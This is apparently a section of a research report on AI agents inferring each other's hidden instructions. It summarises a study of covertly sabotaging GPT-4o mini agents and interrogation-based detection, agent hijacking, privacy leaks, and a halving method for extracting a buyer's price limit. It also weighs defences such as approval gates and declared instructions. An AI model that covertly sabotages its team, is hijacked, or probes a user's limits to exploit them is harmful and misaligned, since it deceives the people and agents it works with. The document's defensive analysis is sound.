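*Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies how to identify a team member that is secretly working against its team. Teams of GPT-4o mini agents answered multiple-choice questions, and one agent in each team had hidden instructions to mislead or delay the others while appearing cooperative. A detector that could not see the agents' prompts scored each agent from 1 to 10 on six personality traits, including honesty. It tracked changes in these scores and asked follow-up questions based on a police interrogation technique.

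The detector caught between 56% and 78% of the saboteurs, depending on the saboteurs' method and how the team was organised. Between 16% and 25% of the agents it flagged were innocent. These percentages are consistent with a test of 80 saboteurs per condition, in which the detector caught 45 to 62 and wrongly flagged 12 to 16 other agents. It did much better on saboteurs who made no effort to hide, catching up to 95%.

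As with the auditors' false alarms, a much larger share of flagged agents would be innocent in practice, because every team in the test had a saboteur. If only 10 teams in 100 had one, the detector would catch about 7 saboteurs and wrongly flag about 17 other agents. The detector also judges only whether an agent has a hidden aim, which is easier than working out what a shop's agent has been told.

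### Who gains when agents can read each other

When agents work out each other's preferences, both sides can gain, as in the bicycle deal that combined faster delivery with a warranty, but only if the agents use what they learn to propose deals that benefit both. A program's estimates helped the parties in the sports facility negotiation propose such deals, while the informed sellers in the car negotiations mostly failed to.

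Discovering a price limit is different, because it mostly moves money from one side to the other. Suppose the buyer would pay up to $400, the shop would accept as little as $300, and they would settle on $350 if neither knew the other's limit. If the shop's agent discovers the buyer's limit, it can hold out for $399, and the buyer then pays the shop $49 more. Both sides benefit from knowing the limits only when no deal is possible, because they can then stop negotiating.

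The buyer loses money this way only if the shop's agent finds the buyer's limit and then exploits it. In TERMS-Bench, some strong models bargained very well once they knew the other side's limit, but their own estimates of it didn't improve during the negotiation. Buyers are therefore protected mainly because models are poor at inferring the limit, and developers are likely to reduce that weakness.

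An agent that is good at inferring aims could also notice that its partner is hostile, or that an attacker has hijacked its partner with new instructions. This works only if the new aim affects what the partner writes or does. *Who's the Mole?* suggests that it often does, but less clearly when the partner tries to hide it. False alarms can also do harm, since a buyer's agent that wrongly suspects an honest shop may walk away from a good deal. Attackers can probe other agents too. Whoever wrote the "PINEAPPLE" post could have used the replies as a list of agents that are easy to hijack.

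The privacy risk depends on what the agent knows and how carefully it guards that information. Across all the models in *SOTOPIA-TOM*, 30.9% of scenarios without an aid contained at least one violation. The other agents weren't determined attackers, though their objectives included a hint or two about each other's secrets. An agent can also give away a private fact without stating it. If a Dot declines every Thursday afternoon meeting for two months, another agent may guess that its user is having regular medical treatment.

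When agents infer each other's instructions, most of the benefit comes from learning preferences, which they could often just tell each other, while most of the harm comes from learning limits and private facts, which users have good reason to hide. This is a reason to control what agents disclose instead of relying on how well they guess.

### Alternatives to guessing

Developers have several ways to do this, but researchers have tested only some of them.

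| Response | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Tell the agent to keep its prompt secret | Tested in *Just Ask*, with a modest effect |
| Keep secrets out of the agent's context | In use for card details and passwords, apparently untested for price limits |
| Give the agent rules about what it may share | Used throughout *SOTOPIA-TOM*, where agents still leaked secrets |
| Publish the instructions that others may know | Apparently untested |
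| Check who is behind an agent | In use on Moltbook, apparently untested as protection against hidden aims |
| Remove a suspicious agent or remind it of its role | Tested by Xie and colleagues, with mixed results |

An agent can't disclose information it doesn't have. Constantin reports that Meta stores passwords and card details so that Muse can't see them. A budget is harder to keep from the agent, because the agent needs it to do its job. In Keverenge's example of a Dot looking for an apartment, the user starts by telling it the budget.

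A developer could put the limit in a separate program that only tells the agent whether an offer is acceptable. But if the shop's agent can get these answers without committing to a sale, it can find the limit by repeatedly halving the range. There are 101 possible whole-dollar limits from $300 to $400, so seven yes/no answers are enough. Making every "yes" a binding sale doesn't solve the problem, because the shop can start high and come down a dollar at a time until the program accepts. The program would have to restrict the number of offers or refuse some acceptable ones, which means doing part of the bargaining itself.

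Agents would have less to infer about each other if they declared their instructions. Agent2Agent, an open protocol that Google introduced in 2025, already has agents publish "Agent Cards" that describe what they can do and how to contact them. A shop could also list on its agent's card any instructions it doesn't mind sharing, such as "offers warranties, gives no discounts".

A shop that gives discounts has a reason to declare that it doesn't. Declarations are most believable when the shop gains nothing by lying, as with the days on which it can deliver, or when somebody can check them later. Muse keeps a record of every action it takes. If a shop's agent did the same, an independent inspector could compare its behaviour with its declared instructions, though the shop would have to agree to this.

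Checking an agent's credentials identifies who is responsible for it, but not what its owner has told it to do. Moltbook's creators built it partly to let agents verify their identities, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* (2026). A customer cheated by a verified agent can complain to its owner. But verification doesn't prevent one owner from running many agents. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as shared naming patterns or duplicate posts, among 13.7% of Moltbook's agents. A hijacked agent would also still pass the check, because its identity hasn't changed.

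Xie and colleagues found that removing agents flagged as suspicious raised a team's accuracy by around 10 percentage points in several settings but lowered it on programming tasks, perhaps because the team lost a useful member. On those tasks, reminding the flagged agent of its proper role worked better, raising accuracy by 2 to 4 points.

Developers can also limit the damage from attacks they don't detect. A separate system called Sentinel sits between Muse and the internet, allows low-risk actions, and asks the user to approve consequential ones. If it works as Meta describes, it should stop a hijacked Muse from making a large payment without permission, even if nobody has noticed the hijacking. It gives less protection against a shop's agent that has guessed the user's limit, because the user would see an ordinary request to pay $399 and might well approve it.
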